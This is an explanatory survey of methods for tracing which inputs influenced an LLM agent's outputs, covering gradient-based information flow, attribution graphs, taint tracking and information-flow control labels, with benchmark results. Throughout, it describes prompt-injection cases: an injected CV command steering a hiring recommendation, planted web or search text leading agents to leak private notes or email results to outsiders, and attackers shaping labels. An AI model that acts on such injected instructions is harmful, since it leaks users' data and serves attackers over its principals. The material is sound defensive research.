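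Štorek and colleagues use the same curvature to define Geometric Information Flow, a measure of information in bits. To measure the flow from a span of text, they add noise U, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ, to every entry of the span's embeddings and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model then produces a next token Y. The flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the noise. If the noise doesn't affect the model's probabilities, the flow is 0.

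Computing this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over every possible value of the noise. Štorek and colleagues instead approximate the effect of a small change u in four steps:

1. The change moves the model's final vector by about Ju, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates of change of that vector with respect to the span's embeddings.
2. The output matrix W turns this movement into a change in the logits, WJu.
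3. For a small logit change d, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is about ½ dᵀFd, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ and p is the list of next-token probabilities.
4. Substituting d = WJu gives ½ uᵀMu, where

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

dᵀFd is the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its probability. It is correctly 0 when every logit rises by the same amount, because softmax then gives the same probabilities as before. A change to the logit of a token with almost no probability adds little to the variance.

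Štorek and colleagues then replace the model with a simpler channel that multiplies the noise by a matrix and adds further random noise of its own. They choose the matrix so that small changes in the span have the same effect as in the model. The mutual information of this channel has an exact formula, which they call the capacity:

capacity = ½ log det(I + τM)

Here I is the identity matrix, and a base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. When τ is small, the capacity is approximately (τ/2) tr M nats, where the trace tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries. Štorek and colleagues call this trace the span's influence.

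### What the theorem proves

Their soundness theorem states that

I(U; Y) ≤ capacity + o(τ) as τ → 0

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For weak enough noise, the capacity therefore doesn't understate the flow by more than a negligible amount.

The theorem assumes that the model is regular near the actual prompt. Let h be the final vector as a function of the span's embeddings. There must be a radius r and a constant K such that, for every change δ no longer than r,

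‖h(x + δ) − h(x) − Jδ‖ ≤ K‖δ‖²

The final vector must move almost in a straight line for small changes, with an error that grows no faster than the square of the change. This is a mild requirement for a smooth network. But the theorem doesn't give r or K for any particular model, so it doesn't show how weak the noise must be.

The proof starts from the exact flow, which is the average divergence of the noisy outputs from their own mean. Measuring divergence from the original output p instead of the mean cannot lower this average. By the approximation above, the new average is (τ/2) tr M + o(τ). The capacity differs from (τ/2) tr M by at most τ²(tr M)²/4, which also shrinks faster than τ. Štorek and colleagues verified the argument in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This rules out mistakes in the algebra but doesn't test whether a deployed model behaves as the approximation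 predicts.

### Estimating the trace with random probes

Calculating M directly takes a backward pass for every entry of the final vector, which has 2,880 entries in gpt-oss-120b and 5,376 in Gemma 4 31B. Štorek and colleagues avoid this by estimating only the trace. If z is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then zᵀMz equals tr M on average, because the product of two different entries averages 0 and each squared entry averages 1.

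For each probe z, the software computes Jz, applies W, F and Wᵀ in turn, and sends the result back through the network. It never has to construct M. A refinement called Hutch++ brings the estimate within a fraction ε of the true trace, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

2 + 4 / (ε√δ)

such computations. (Here δ is the chance of failure.) For a 10% error with 95% confidence, that is about 181.

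The researchers compared estimated and exact scores for 150 output tokens, using the small Qwen 3 0.6B model. They tested precision settings up to 64. At a setting of 8, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the exact scores, but their relative error was about 41%. At 64, the error was still 36%. The estimates are therefore much better for finding the most influential tokens than for measuring how many bits came from each.

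### Two calculations

Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens, "9" and "8", and the noise is a single number with τ = 1. If the logit difference changes by 4 for each unit of noise, then

M = 4² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "9". The table compares the capacity with the exact flow, found by numerical integration on the assumption that the rate stays at 4 throughout.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
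|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 0.158 |
| Capacity, ½ log₂(1 + M) | 1.16 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Exact flow | 0.58 bits | 0.35 bits |

The span has the same effect on the logits in both columns, but its capacity is about eleven times smaller when the model is confident. The factor p(1 − p) applies to every source, so a confident output can show little flow from any of them. This doesn't change the sources' ranking for that token, but it makes a fixed threshold in bits risky.

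At p = 0.99, the capacity is also less than a third of the exact flow. The log-odds start at about 4.6, and noise with a standard deviation of 4 makes "8" the more likely token about one time in eight. The capacity misses these reversals because it uses the slope at the starting point, where the probability is almost flat. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the limit of vanishing noise. (At p = 0.5 the capacity errs the other way, and even exceeds the one bit that a choice between two tokens can convey.)

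The other calculation adds a second span with the same gradient, at p = 0.5. The spans have a capacity of 1.16 bits each, for a sum of 2.32. Treating them as one span gives a matrix with 4 in every position, so

joint capacity = ½ log₂(5 × 5 − 4 × 4) = ½ log₂ 9 ≈ 1.58 bits

The joint capacity is smaller than the sum because both spans move the same logit difference, so capacities are not shares of a total. The traces add up, to 4 + 4 = 8, but they ignore how the spans combine. If the second span had a gradient of −4, it would push the model towards "8" instead of "9", but all these numbers would stay the same. So a high score shows that the output is sensitive to a span, but not which answer the span favors.

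### The hiring example

For the assistant that screens job applicants, Štorek and colleagues report that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the command injected into the CV, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the remaining context. They interpret this pattern as characteristic of an attack, because the recommendation depended more on the applicant's command than on the employer's criteria.

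The comparison is informative, but it doesn't show that the injected text supplied 82 of 125 bits, or 66%, of the recommendation. A span's length also affects its score, because the noise applies to every token in the span and the trace sums their influences. A long trusted document could outscore a short malicious command even if the command determined the decision.

### Tests on agents

Štorek and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. AgentDojo and MSB place malicious instructions in the text that agents read, while AgentDAM tests whether agents disclose private information on websites. The agents ran on six open-weight models: Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 4 31B, and gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

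None of the benchmarks records which text caused an action, so the researchers could not check the flow scores against known causes. Instead, they used annotations of the injected instructions and private details. For each action, they calculated the fraction of the k highest-ranked tokens that fell inside the annotated text, then took the highest fraction in each run. They tested whether this maximum was higher in runs where the agent violated the policy.

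The table gives the average AUROC over the six models for k = 10 and k = 50. The AUROC is the chance that a random violating run scores higher than a random compliant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Single-logit gradient" is a version that ranks tokens by their effect on the logit of the token the agent produced. RTBAS is an earlier method based on attention.

| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
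|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Information Flow | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.75 |
| Single-logit gradient | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| RTBAS | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.57 |

Gradients clearly beat attention on average, although RTBAS beat gradients with Gemma 4 on AgentDojo. Using the whole distribution instead of one logit made little difference on this measure, so most of the success did not depend on the new theory.

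The researchers also asked GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, to pick out the influential tokens in a sample of runs. Averaged over the models, its AUROC rose from 0.73 at k = 5 to 0.87 at k = 50, while that of the flow scores rose from 0.80 to 0.91. The average cost was about $148 for GPT-5.5 and $16 for the flow scores.

A method that always ranked the injected text highest would fail this test, because it would give compliant and violating runs the same score. So the results are evidence that the scores reflect whether the agent acted on the text. They don't show that the ranking is right for other sources, or that the size of a score is meaningful. The labels can also be wrong about influence. In one AgentDojo run, Qwen 3 14B sent an email to the attacker's address with the wrong message, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. The method attributed 31% of the flow into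 the address to the injected text.

In another experiment, a language model judged whether each action was allowed after seeing only the task, the action and the one to three most influential spans. Its accuracy measures were 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as when the same model read the whole run. With three spans, Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than 1/81 of the cost.

Computing the scores with Qwen 3 0.6B instead of the agent's own model changed the combined measure of precision and recall by at most 0.7 percentage points, even when the agent was gpt-oss-120b. This helps when the agent's weights are secret. But a small model's gradients can't directly show what a different model used. The scores may instead identify text that would influence almost any model, and the judge may then compensate for differences between the rankings.

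### Why the bound doesn't cover replaced text

Suppose that, in the confident case from the calculations, removing a span has the same effect as moving the noise by two units towards "8". The log-odds of "9" fall from 4.6 to −3.4, so its probability falls from 99% to about 3%. The answer depends almost entirely on the span, even though the span's capacity is only 0.11 bits.

The theorem doesn't exclude this because it covers weak noise in random directions. Someone who rewrites a web page chooses the direction, and replacing one word with another can move an embedding much further than the noise does. The gradient was accurate in this example, since the log-odds changed at a constant rate. In a real network the rate itself changes, and M contains only the network's first derivatives at the original text. If replacing the text changes the embeddings by δ, then

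f(x + δ) − f(x) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives of f.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how much these later terms matter when activations inside a model are replaced. They compared gradient estimates of the effects with the actual effects in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the gradient understated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th.

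Adding the second-order term usually reduced the error, though sometimes only slightly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 20% to 8% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 51% on factual questions. With Pythia-410M on the names task, adding the term raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the replacement was too large for the approximation. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

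A few real replacements can show how far the estimates are off. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026) found that the errors for different components on one prompt often have the same sign. They measured a small sample exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computation to check only the largest estimates. These experiments tested internal components, so the numbers may differ for spans of text.

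A low score on a gradient-based measure is therefore weak evidence that a source had no effect. In one of Štorek and colleagues' examples, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public comment that mentions a neighbor's name but not his address. Their method gives the address a flow of zero, while attention in the last layer gives it 9%. They describe this as certifying zero flow, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. Replacing the address in the notes and running the agent again would test whether the address affected the comment.

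## Influence that passes through the model's own earlier text

Assistants often write notes, summaries or reasoning before they answer, and then read what they wrote. Suppose the events company's assistant reads the fan page on Monday and saves the note "Halden Arena: 9,100 seats". On Thursday a user asks for the capacity, and the assistant loads the note but not the page. The answer "9,100" depends on the page, because without it the note would list a different figure. But the page isn't in Thursday's context, so a method that scores only that context can't attribute the answer to the page.

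Something similar can happen within one conversation. If an investigator deletes the page but keeps the note, the model can still copy 9,100 from the note. The page may get a small score, since the vectors at the note's positions can contain information from the page. But the page mainly affected the words of the note, which leave-one-out scoring holds fixed.

### Multiplying along the paths

Suppose a method divides the influence on the note and on the answer as follows:

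| | Question | Fan page | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the note | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Direct influence on the answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

To find each input's total share, an investigator multiplies the numbers along each path to the answer and adds up the paths:

fan page: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

question: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

Direct scoring assigns the page no influence. If the investigator also ignores the model's note because it wasn't part of the original input, the question looks like the only source of the output.

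This calculation requires scores that are never negative, so it can't represent a page that made the model leave something out of the note. The scores for each piece of text must also add up to 1. Raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 therefore become the same shares as raw scores of 2 and 1, and no share remains for knowledge stored in the model's weights.

Multiplication also assumes that the part of the note the answer used has the same mix of sources as the whole note. Suppose the note contains a seat count from the venue file and a long description of the parking from the fan page. The fan page might account for 70% of the note and none of the seat count, but multiplication would still attribute 63% of an answer about seats to it. Scoring each sentence of the note separately would mostly fix this.

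The calculation has no term for interactions either, so it divides any joint effect among the sources.

### Attribution graphs over generated text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turn this calculation into a general method called CAGE. Unlike graphs of a model's internal features, its graphs connect pieces of text:

1. Use any attribution method to score the influence of every earlier token, from the prompt or from the model, on each generated token.
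2. Replace negative scores with 0, and divide the scores for each generated token by their sum.
3. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each token and zeros in the rows for the prompt.
4. Add up the influence along paths of every length:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. The entry of A² for the answer and the page is 0.9 × 0.7, as in the example. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence runs only forwards. Walker and Ewetz use sentences instead of tokens to save computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that read images, counting both direct contributions and those that pass through intermediate reasoning.

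Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They compared each method with CAGE to the same method without the indirect paths. On a dataset of arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, they measured how evenly each method spread attribution across the original sentences. A sentence counts as covered if its share of the total attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With Qwen 3 4B and scores based on replacing sentences, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44.

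However, this measure is easy to satisfy. In a problem with three original sentences and two irrelevant ones, a method that scored all five equally would give each 20%, which is within the accepted range of 17–50%, so its coverage would be perfect. Part of CAGE's gain may therefore come from spreading its scores more widely.

The deletion tests are better evidence. The researchers removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. They used the arithmetic problems, a task of repeating facts from a list, and questions that need several reasoning steps. CAGE did better in every comparison, with average improvements of 11–16%.

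Walker and Ewetz also tried keeping the negative scores and dropping the normalisation. Values could then grow very large or change sign repeatedly along the paths, and the results were usually worse. This is a practical reason to exclude negative scores, even though doing so hides suppression.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, provide signed scores by measuring how masking the context changes the log-probability of a fixed response. If the response includes both the note and the answer, its log-probability is

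log p(note, answer | inputs) = log p(note | inputs) + log p(answer | inputs, note)

The first term captures the page's effect on the note, so the page gets credit even if the answer copies only from the note. But the page also gets credit for parts of the note that the answer didn't use.

### Tracing a conversation backwards

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces dependencies through conversations in which an assistant uses tools. In one example, an airline assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Scoring the whole conversation in one pass points to the turn that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The assistant had worked out the customer's eligibility several turns earlier, from a health reason the customer gave and an insurance field in the booking record.

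Tokengeist starts from the statement to be explained and scores every sentence in the earlier turns. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and the method follows the top three turns:

- If the user or the system wrote the turn, the path ends there.
- If the assistant wrote it, the method scores the turns before it in the same way.
- If it is a tool result, the method goes to the assistant's call to that tool and continues from there.

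Tokengeist repeats this for up to eight steps, then removes links that score below 85% of the strongest link's score from the same turn. It returns a graph of dependencies, while CAGE returns a percentage for each source.

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. The conversations came from two existing datasets, ConFETTI (tasks such as travel and banking) and TauBench (airlines and retail). The table gives averages over four open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Edge F1 combines precision and recall for the links between turns, and source recall is the percentage of original sources found.

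| Scoring method | Dataset | Edge F1: one pass / Tokengeist | Source recall: one pass / Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | ConFETTI | 38.4 / 70.3 | 33.7 / 91.9 |
| | TauBench | 18.8 / 52.5 | 15.4 / 86.9 |
| ContextCite | ConFETTI | 38.1 / 65.8 | 39.1 / 83.9 |
| | TauBench | 17.1 / 48.6 | 24.0 / 78.2 |
| Similarity of meaning | ConFETTI | 26.7 / 37.4 | 58.5 / 80.7 |
| | TauBench | 10.3 / 14.7 | 39.8 / 76.5 |

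Some of the improvement in edge F1 comes from the fixed rule that links each tool result to its call. Adding only that rule to one-pass attention raised edge F1 on TauBench from 18.8 to 30.4 but raised source recall only from 15.4 to 16.2. Distance in the text explains only part of the failure of one-pass scoring. Among TauBench sources within four turns of the statement, one-pass attention found 59% of those one step away in the graph but only 21% of those two or three steps away.

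Language models also made the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the statements, and four OpenAI models independently drew a graph for each. A majority vote selected most of the final graphs, and one of the researchers settled 52 difficult cases. In an earlier check, three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and accepted 95%, including some with minor problems. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with this annotation standard, not with the model's actual causal process.

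The standard favors Tokengeist in one respect, because both treat every tool result as dependent on its call. This rule also affects what counts as an original source. If the assistant fetched the fan page with a tool, the path would run from "9,100" to the page, then to the call and finally to the user's question. Source recall would measure whether the method reached the question, but someone worried about untrusted text would want to stop at the page. The page would still appear in the graph, so the score for finding the right turns is more relevant here. With Llama-3.1-8B and attention on TauBench, that score rose from 24.4 to 67.8.

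Most of these experiments also used one model to analyze a conversation that another wrote. Tang and colleagues therefore had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the assistant's turns and then trace their own text. Tokengeist still beat one-pass scoring in every comparison, although the usable statements had shorter dependency chains than usual.

### Paraphrases, decisions and stored memories

Investigators often have only a log of what an agent read, wrote and did. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a system that uses such logs to find out whether untrusted text influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It covers three kinds of influence that simple text matching can miss:

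- **Paraphrase.** A web page tells an agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, but in different words. The report reveals the diagnosis without repeating any sentence of the note.
- **Decisions.** A search result claims that a new procedure requires sending all results to an outside address. The agent sends them there, but the message contains none of the search result's text.
- **Memory.** An agent stores a confidential forecast, and days later another session uses it in a report.

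NeuroTaint records the source of each piece of text in a graph, which it saves with the agent's memory. When the agent takes a sensitive action, the system first checks whether the action contains content from a source. It looks for a unique marker it planted in the source, overlapping words and similar meaning, checking the whole source before smaller pieces.

If NeuroTaint finds no match, it prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would have taken the same action if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source. This prediction is weaker evidence than running the agent again. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so it can miss a malicious instruction that appears on two pages.

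Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content was meant to influence the action. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a security system that labels data. In this comparison, FIDES relied mainly on whether a path existed from an untrusted source to the action. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.94, while FIDES had 0.51 and 0.54. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, so part of the gap may come from how it worked with those frameworks.

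NeuroTaint missed 13 cases, ten of them because repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had left too little similarity to detect. The other three involved decisions. Most of its 16 false alarms were outputs on the same topic as the source or outputs the model could have produced from its training alone. Comparing meanings can't distinguish a paraphrase of the fan page from a fact the model learned in training.

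The labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, which may differ from what happened in a given run. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.94 to 0.55. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models block some attacks before the action occurs, in which case some of the results counted as misses would be correct.

### Writing the note again

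The most direct way to measure the whole effect of the page is to remove it and have the model write both the note and the answer again. In an invented example, the assistant always answers from its note. With the page, the note lists 9,100 in 90% of runs, and without the page it does so in 2%. The assistant answers "9,100" 95% of the time if the note lists that figure and 5% of the time if it doesn't:

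with the page: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

without the page: 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07

Removing the page lowers the probability of "9,100" by about 79 percentage points, but it changes nothing if the note stays fixed. The page therefore affected the assistant's behavior only through the note.

Regeneration needs many runs because the model's random choices also change the text. Twenty runs with the page and twenty without would be enough to detect the effect in this example. But if both probabilities were near 50% and differed by five percentage points, it would take about 800 runs of each kind for the difference to equal two standard errors.

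Reusing the random numbers from the original run can reduce this variation. A program can choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's log-probability and picking the highest total. Reusing those numbers after removing the page keeps the original token unless another token has become more likely relative to it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this approach to keep the new text close to the original. If nobody saved the random numbers, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer values that are consistent with the observed text. Once the two texts differ in length, though, the same random number may apply to unrelated words.

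The new answer may also be hard to compare with the old one. Without the page, the assistant might ask which arena the user means or give only the number of parking spaces. An investigator can reduce this difficulty by choosing a specific outcome in advance, such as whether the answer gives 9,100 as the capacity.

With agents, the rest of the conversation may stop making sense, because a recorded tool result fits only if the new tool call makes the same request. Tang and colleagues had models rewrite the assistant's turns with the original context intact. Even with up to eight attempts at each tool call, the models reproduced only 44–51% of them. Removing a source would probably lower that share.

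Researchers also measure the importance of a sentence in the model's reasoning by removing it and having the model regenerate everything from that point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that the most influential sentences typically set out a plan or return to an earlier step. But *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often write the removed idea again later. If an investigator deletes the note but leaves the fan page in the context, the assistant may write "9,100 seats" again.

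*Thought Branches* therefore also measures a sentence's importance using only runs in which the idea never returns. This shows what happens when the idea is absent, but those runs may be unusual in other ways. For example, in a run where the assistant never mentions 9,100 again, it may have already started writing about parking.

### When the note is a source itself

If the note merely copies the figure from the fan page, an investigator should trace the figure back to the page, because treating the note as the source hides where the figure came from.

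But a note can also contain something that no input supplied. The assistant might add 700 to 8,400 and write 9,200 by mistake. The page and the venue file explain why it attempted the sum, but the error arose while it was writing the note. Similarly, if the assistant is equally likely to recommend either of two arenas and writes down the first, the inputs explain why both were possible but not why it chose that one. Everything it writes afterwards may depend on that choice.

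The path calculation can allow for this by reserving a share for the note. Suppose the note depends 0.5 on the page and 0.2 on the question, and the remaining 0.3 arose as the model wrote it. The page then gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the answer, the question gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the note gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. CAGE can't produce this result, because its normalisation assigns the note's whole share to earlier text.

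The reserved share is hard to estimate, but an investigator can test whether it matters by having the model write the note several times from the same inputs. If the figure changes between runs, the inputs didn't fully determine it, and some of the influence should be attributed to the note. If the figure never changes, the investigator should trace it to the inputs, the weights or both. A consistent arithmetic mistake would also produce the same figure every time, so the investigator should check whether any input supports it.

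## Labelling a mixed output as trusted or untrusted

Suppose the assistant also enters the arena's capacity in the company's ticketing system, which then sells that many seats. The system accepts only trusted figures, so a program has to give "9,100" a single label before the assistant can enter it. The assistant has read the company's instruction, the venue file and the fan page, and its answer may depend on all three. Information-flow control, a security method that labels data and restricts where data derived from it may go, had rules for this situation long before language models existed.

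### How labels combine

The rules start from an order on the labels. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, T ⊑ U means that trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at or above both:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

A set of labels forms a lattice if every pair has a join and a meet, which is the highest label at or below both. Labels lower in the order are more permissive, because data with these labels may go to more places.

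*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes lattices with more than two labels. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a text. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written a text. The join of two integrity labels is the union of their lists, since anyone on either list could have affected the result.

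A system can track trust and confidentiality together. If the venue file is trusted but confidential, and the fan page is untrusted but public, an answer that draws on both is untrusted and confidential, which is a more restrictive label than either source has. Neither source's label is more permissive than the other, so a lattice may offer several acceptable labels with no best one among them.

### What the conservative rule guarantees

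The usual goal of these rules is noninterference, which means that changing untrusted inputs never changes trusted outputs. A language model's output is partly random, so the condition has to concern probabilities. Let t be all the trusted input, and let u and u′ be any two versions of the untrusted input. Then every output y that carries a trusted label must satisfy

p(y | t, u) = p(y | t, u′)

The conservative rule gives each output the join of the labels of everything the model read. An output is labelled trusted only if the model read no untrusted text, so an attacker could not have changed any of the input. This holds however the model works, provided the input labels are correct.

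Restrictive labels then spread to nearly everything, a problem security researchers call label creep. An assistant's output goes back into its context, and a join can never make a label less restrictive. Once the assistant has read the fan page, everything it writes in that conversation is labelled untrusted, even an answer about another venue. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that permanently lose the use of some of their tools because of a single unvetted document.

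Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks and planted instructions. A basic agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without restrictions. When the system applied the conservative rule and blocked sensitive actions in untrusted contexts, the agent completed 37.5%, even though nobody was attacking it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated agent systems of different sizes and structures. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but no design choice fully prevented the loss.

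Programs that analyze software have the same problem. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that treating every model output as tainted causes many false alarms in such an analysis, since a model may ignore an input or reduce it to a yes or no. For single calls, though, this conservative rule is often right, because most inputs do reach the output, as the counts in *Sightline* showed. The rule is probably overcautious more often in long conversations, where a given action may need only a little of what the agent has read.

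### Asking whether the trusted inputs are enough

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to find a more permissive label by checking whether the model could have managed without the restricted documents. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and all the documents to get an answer y. Its provisional label L is the join of the documents' labels.
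2. For a more permissive label L′, keep only the documents labeled at or below L′, and recalculate the probability of the same answer y. Accept L′ if the answer has become at most slightly less likely. Then try labels that are more permissive still.
3. Choose one of the most permissive labels that passed, and have the model write a new answer y′ from only the documents at or below it.
4. Return y′ with the new label, and discard y.

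"Slightly" refers to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If y has n tokens, its perplexity is

PP(y) = p(y)^(−1/n)

and L′ passes if

PP(y with the permitted documents) − PP(y with all documents) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the investigator sets.

In the original arena example, the three tokens of "9,100" have a joint probability of 0.67 with all the documents and 0.0044 without the fan page. Removing the fan page therefore raises the perplexity from 1.14 to 6.10. With λ = 0.2, a value from one of the paper's experiments, the output falls far short of qualifying for the trusted label. If the venue file also listed 9,100 seats, the answer might still have a probability of 0.60 without the fan page. The perplexity would then rise by only about 0.05, and the output would qualify.

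With more than two labels, the method has to search. In the paper's example, a question asks for the social security numbers and birth dates of two people. Document A has both facts about person 1. Document B has person 2's social security number, C has that person's birth date, and D has both. Each document has its own label, so a combined label is a set of documents.

The search starts with all four and removes one at a time. Without A, the model can't answer, so the search abandons that branch. A, B and C together are enough, but no two of them are, so ABC is one result. A, B and D are also enough, and B can be removed. Neither A nor D is enough alone, so AD is another result. Starting from A, C and D also leads to AD. Neither ABC nor AD contains the other, so the application has to choose between them. Leave-one-out would have identified only A as important, because D duplicates what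 B and C provide together.

The search finds every such minimal set if adding a document never makes the answer less likely. Real documents can violate this condition, as the fan page does by making "8,400" less likely, so the search may miss some sets. It can also take a lot of computation, since fourteen documents with separate labels have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, a single extra scoring is enough.

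### How well the estimates worked

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. The first test used 64 questions like the one about the two people, with 14 documents each. The method found exactly the right sets for 85.94% of the questions with either model. As a baseline, the researchers asked the models which documents had influenced the answer. The smaller model was exactly right for 1.59% of the questions and the larger one for 12.70%.

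These figures slightly overstate how well the method works. It scored the dataset's correct answer rather than one the model had written, and it used an extra step based on Shapley values to discard irrelevant documents. Without that step, exact matches fell to about 81%.

The news test paired reliable articles with unreliable ones on similar topics. With the smaller model and a search tool that always retrieved the relevant articles, the method gave exactly the right label for 74.69% of the questions. It found the more permissive label in 56.72% of cases where one was available. By the paper's measure of missed labels, it proposed a more permissive label in 22.73% of cases even though the answer needed the unreliable article.

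The 74.69% is less impressive than it looks because a more permissive label was available for only 647 of the 3,465 questions, so by these counts the conservative rule would have been exactly right for about 81%. The permissive method doesn't label more answers correctly overall, but it is useful because it helps with some of the other 19%.

In 40 short conversations with an assistant that used search tools, the method improved the label in 17 of 20 possible cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model what had influenced it improved the label in 9 and 16 cases, respectively. Larger models were better at reporting what had influenced them, so newer ones might narrow the gap further. Size still seems to matter. When Xu and colleagues asked the newer Qwen3-8B whether inputs had reached the outputs of real programs, it answered yes for almost 99% of them. Three much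 larger models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, agreed substantially on the same kind of question.

### Why the new answer is safe and the old one isn't

The guarantee comes from the third step, because the method's estimates are wrong too often to provide one. The model writes y′ without seeing the restricted documents, so their text cannot get into it. If the estimate was wrong, the new answer may be worse than the old one, but nothing in it comes from the fan page.

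Keeping the old answer and changing only its label would be unsafe. Suppose a user asks which of two equally suitable arenas to book, and the trusted documents leave the model evenly split. An untrusted fan page makes it almost certain to recommend the Halden Arena, in an answer of 20 tokens. Removing the page halves the probability of that answer but multiplies its perplexity by only 2^(1/20), or about 1.035. A perplexity of 1.2 would rise by only 0.04, which is small enough for the answer to be labelled trusted. The trusted documents were enough to support the recommendation, but the untrusted page led the model to choose it over the alternative. Regenerating the answer without the page restores the even split.

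Averaging over tokens can also hide a dependence on content. In a 60-token answer that mentions the capacity once, making that figure 150 times less likely raises a perplexity of 1.2 by only about 0.1. The label would pass, and the new answer would probably give 8,400. Siddiqui and colleagues found differences of this kind in the test with 40 conversations. The new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the old ones when the trusted sources were sufficient, but much less well when the untrusted source was necessary.

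### Can untrusted text influence the label?

The method decides which label to use by scoring an answer that the model wrote after reading everything, including the untrusted documents. Untrusted text can therefore affect the decision, even though it can't add words to the new answer. With only two labels, the probability that the system returns a particular trusted answer y′ is

p(trusted label | t, u) × p(y′ | t)

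Only the first factor depends on the untrusted text u. Strict noninterference requires the whole product to be independent of u, so the method doesn't satisfy it.

An attacker who controls the fan page could make the original answer so unusual that no trusted subset would support it. The trusted answer would then never appear, and the ticketing system would get no update. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the system less useful this way. The same dependence could reveal information about confidential documents. If an answer gets a public label only when a secret document agrees with the public ones, the label shows whether that document agrees.

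Having several labels gives untrusted text more control, because it can determine which trusted record the answer comes from. Suppose the ticketing system trusts both the venue file, which lists 8,400 seats, and a licensing register, which lists 9,100, and gives them separate labels. If the untrusted fan page lists 9,100, the model's first answer is likely to be "9,100", and the search finds that the register alone is enough to produce it. The system then writes a new answer from the register and gives it the register's label. If the page had listed 8,400, the same procedure would have led to the venue file.

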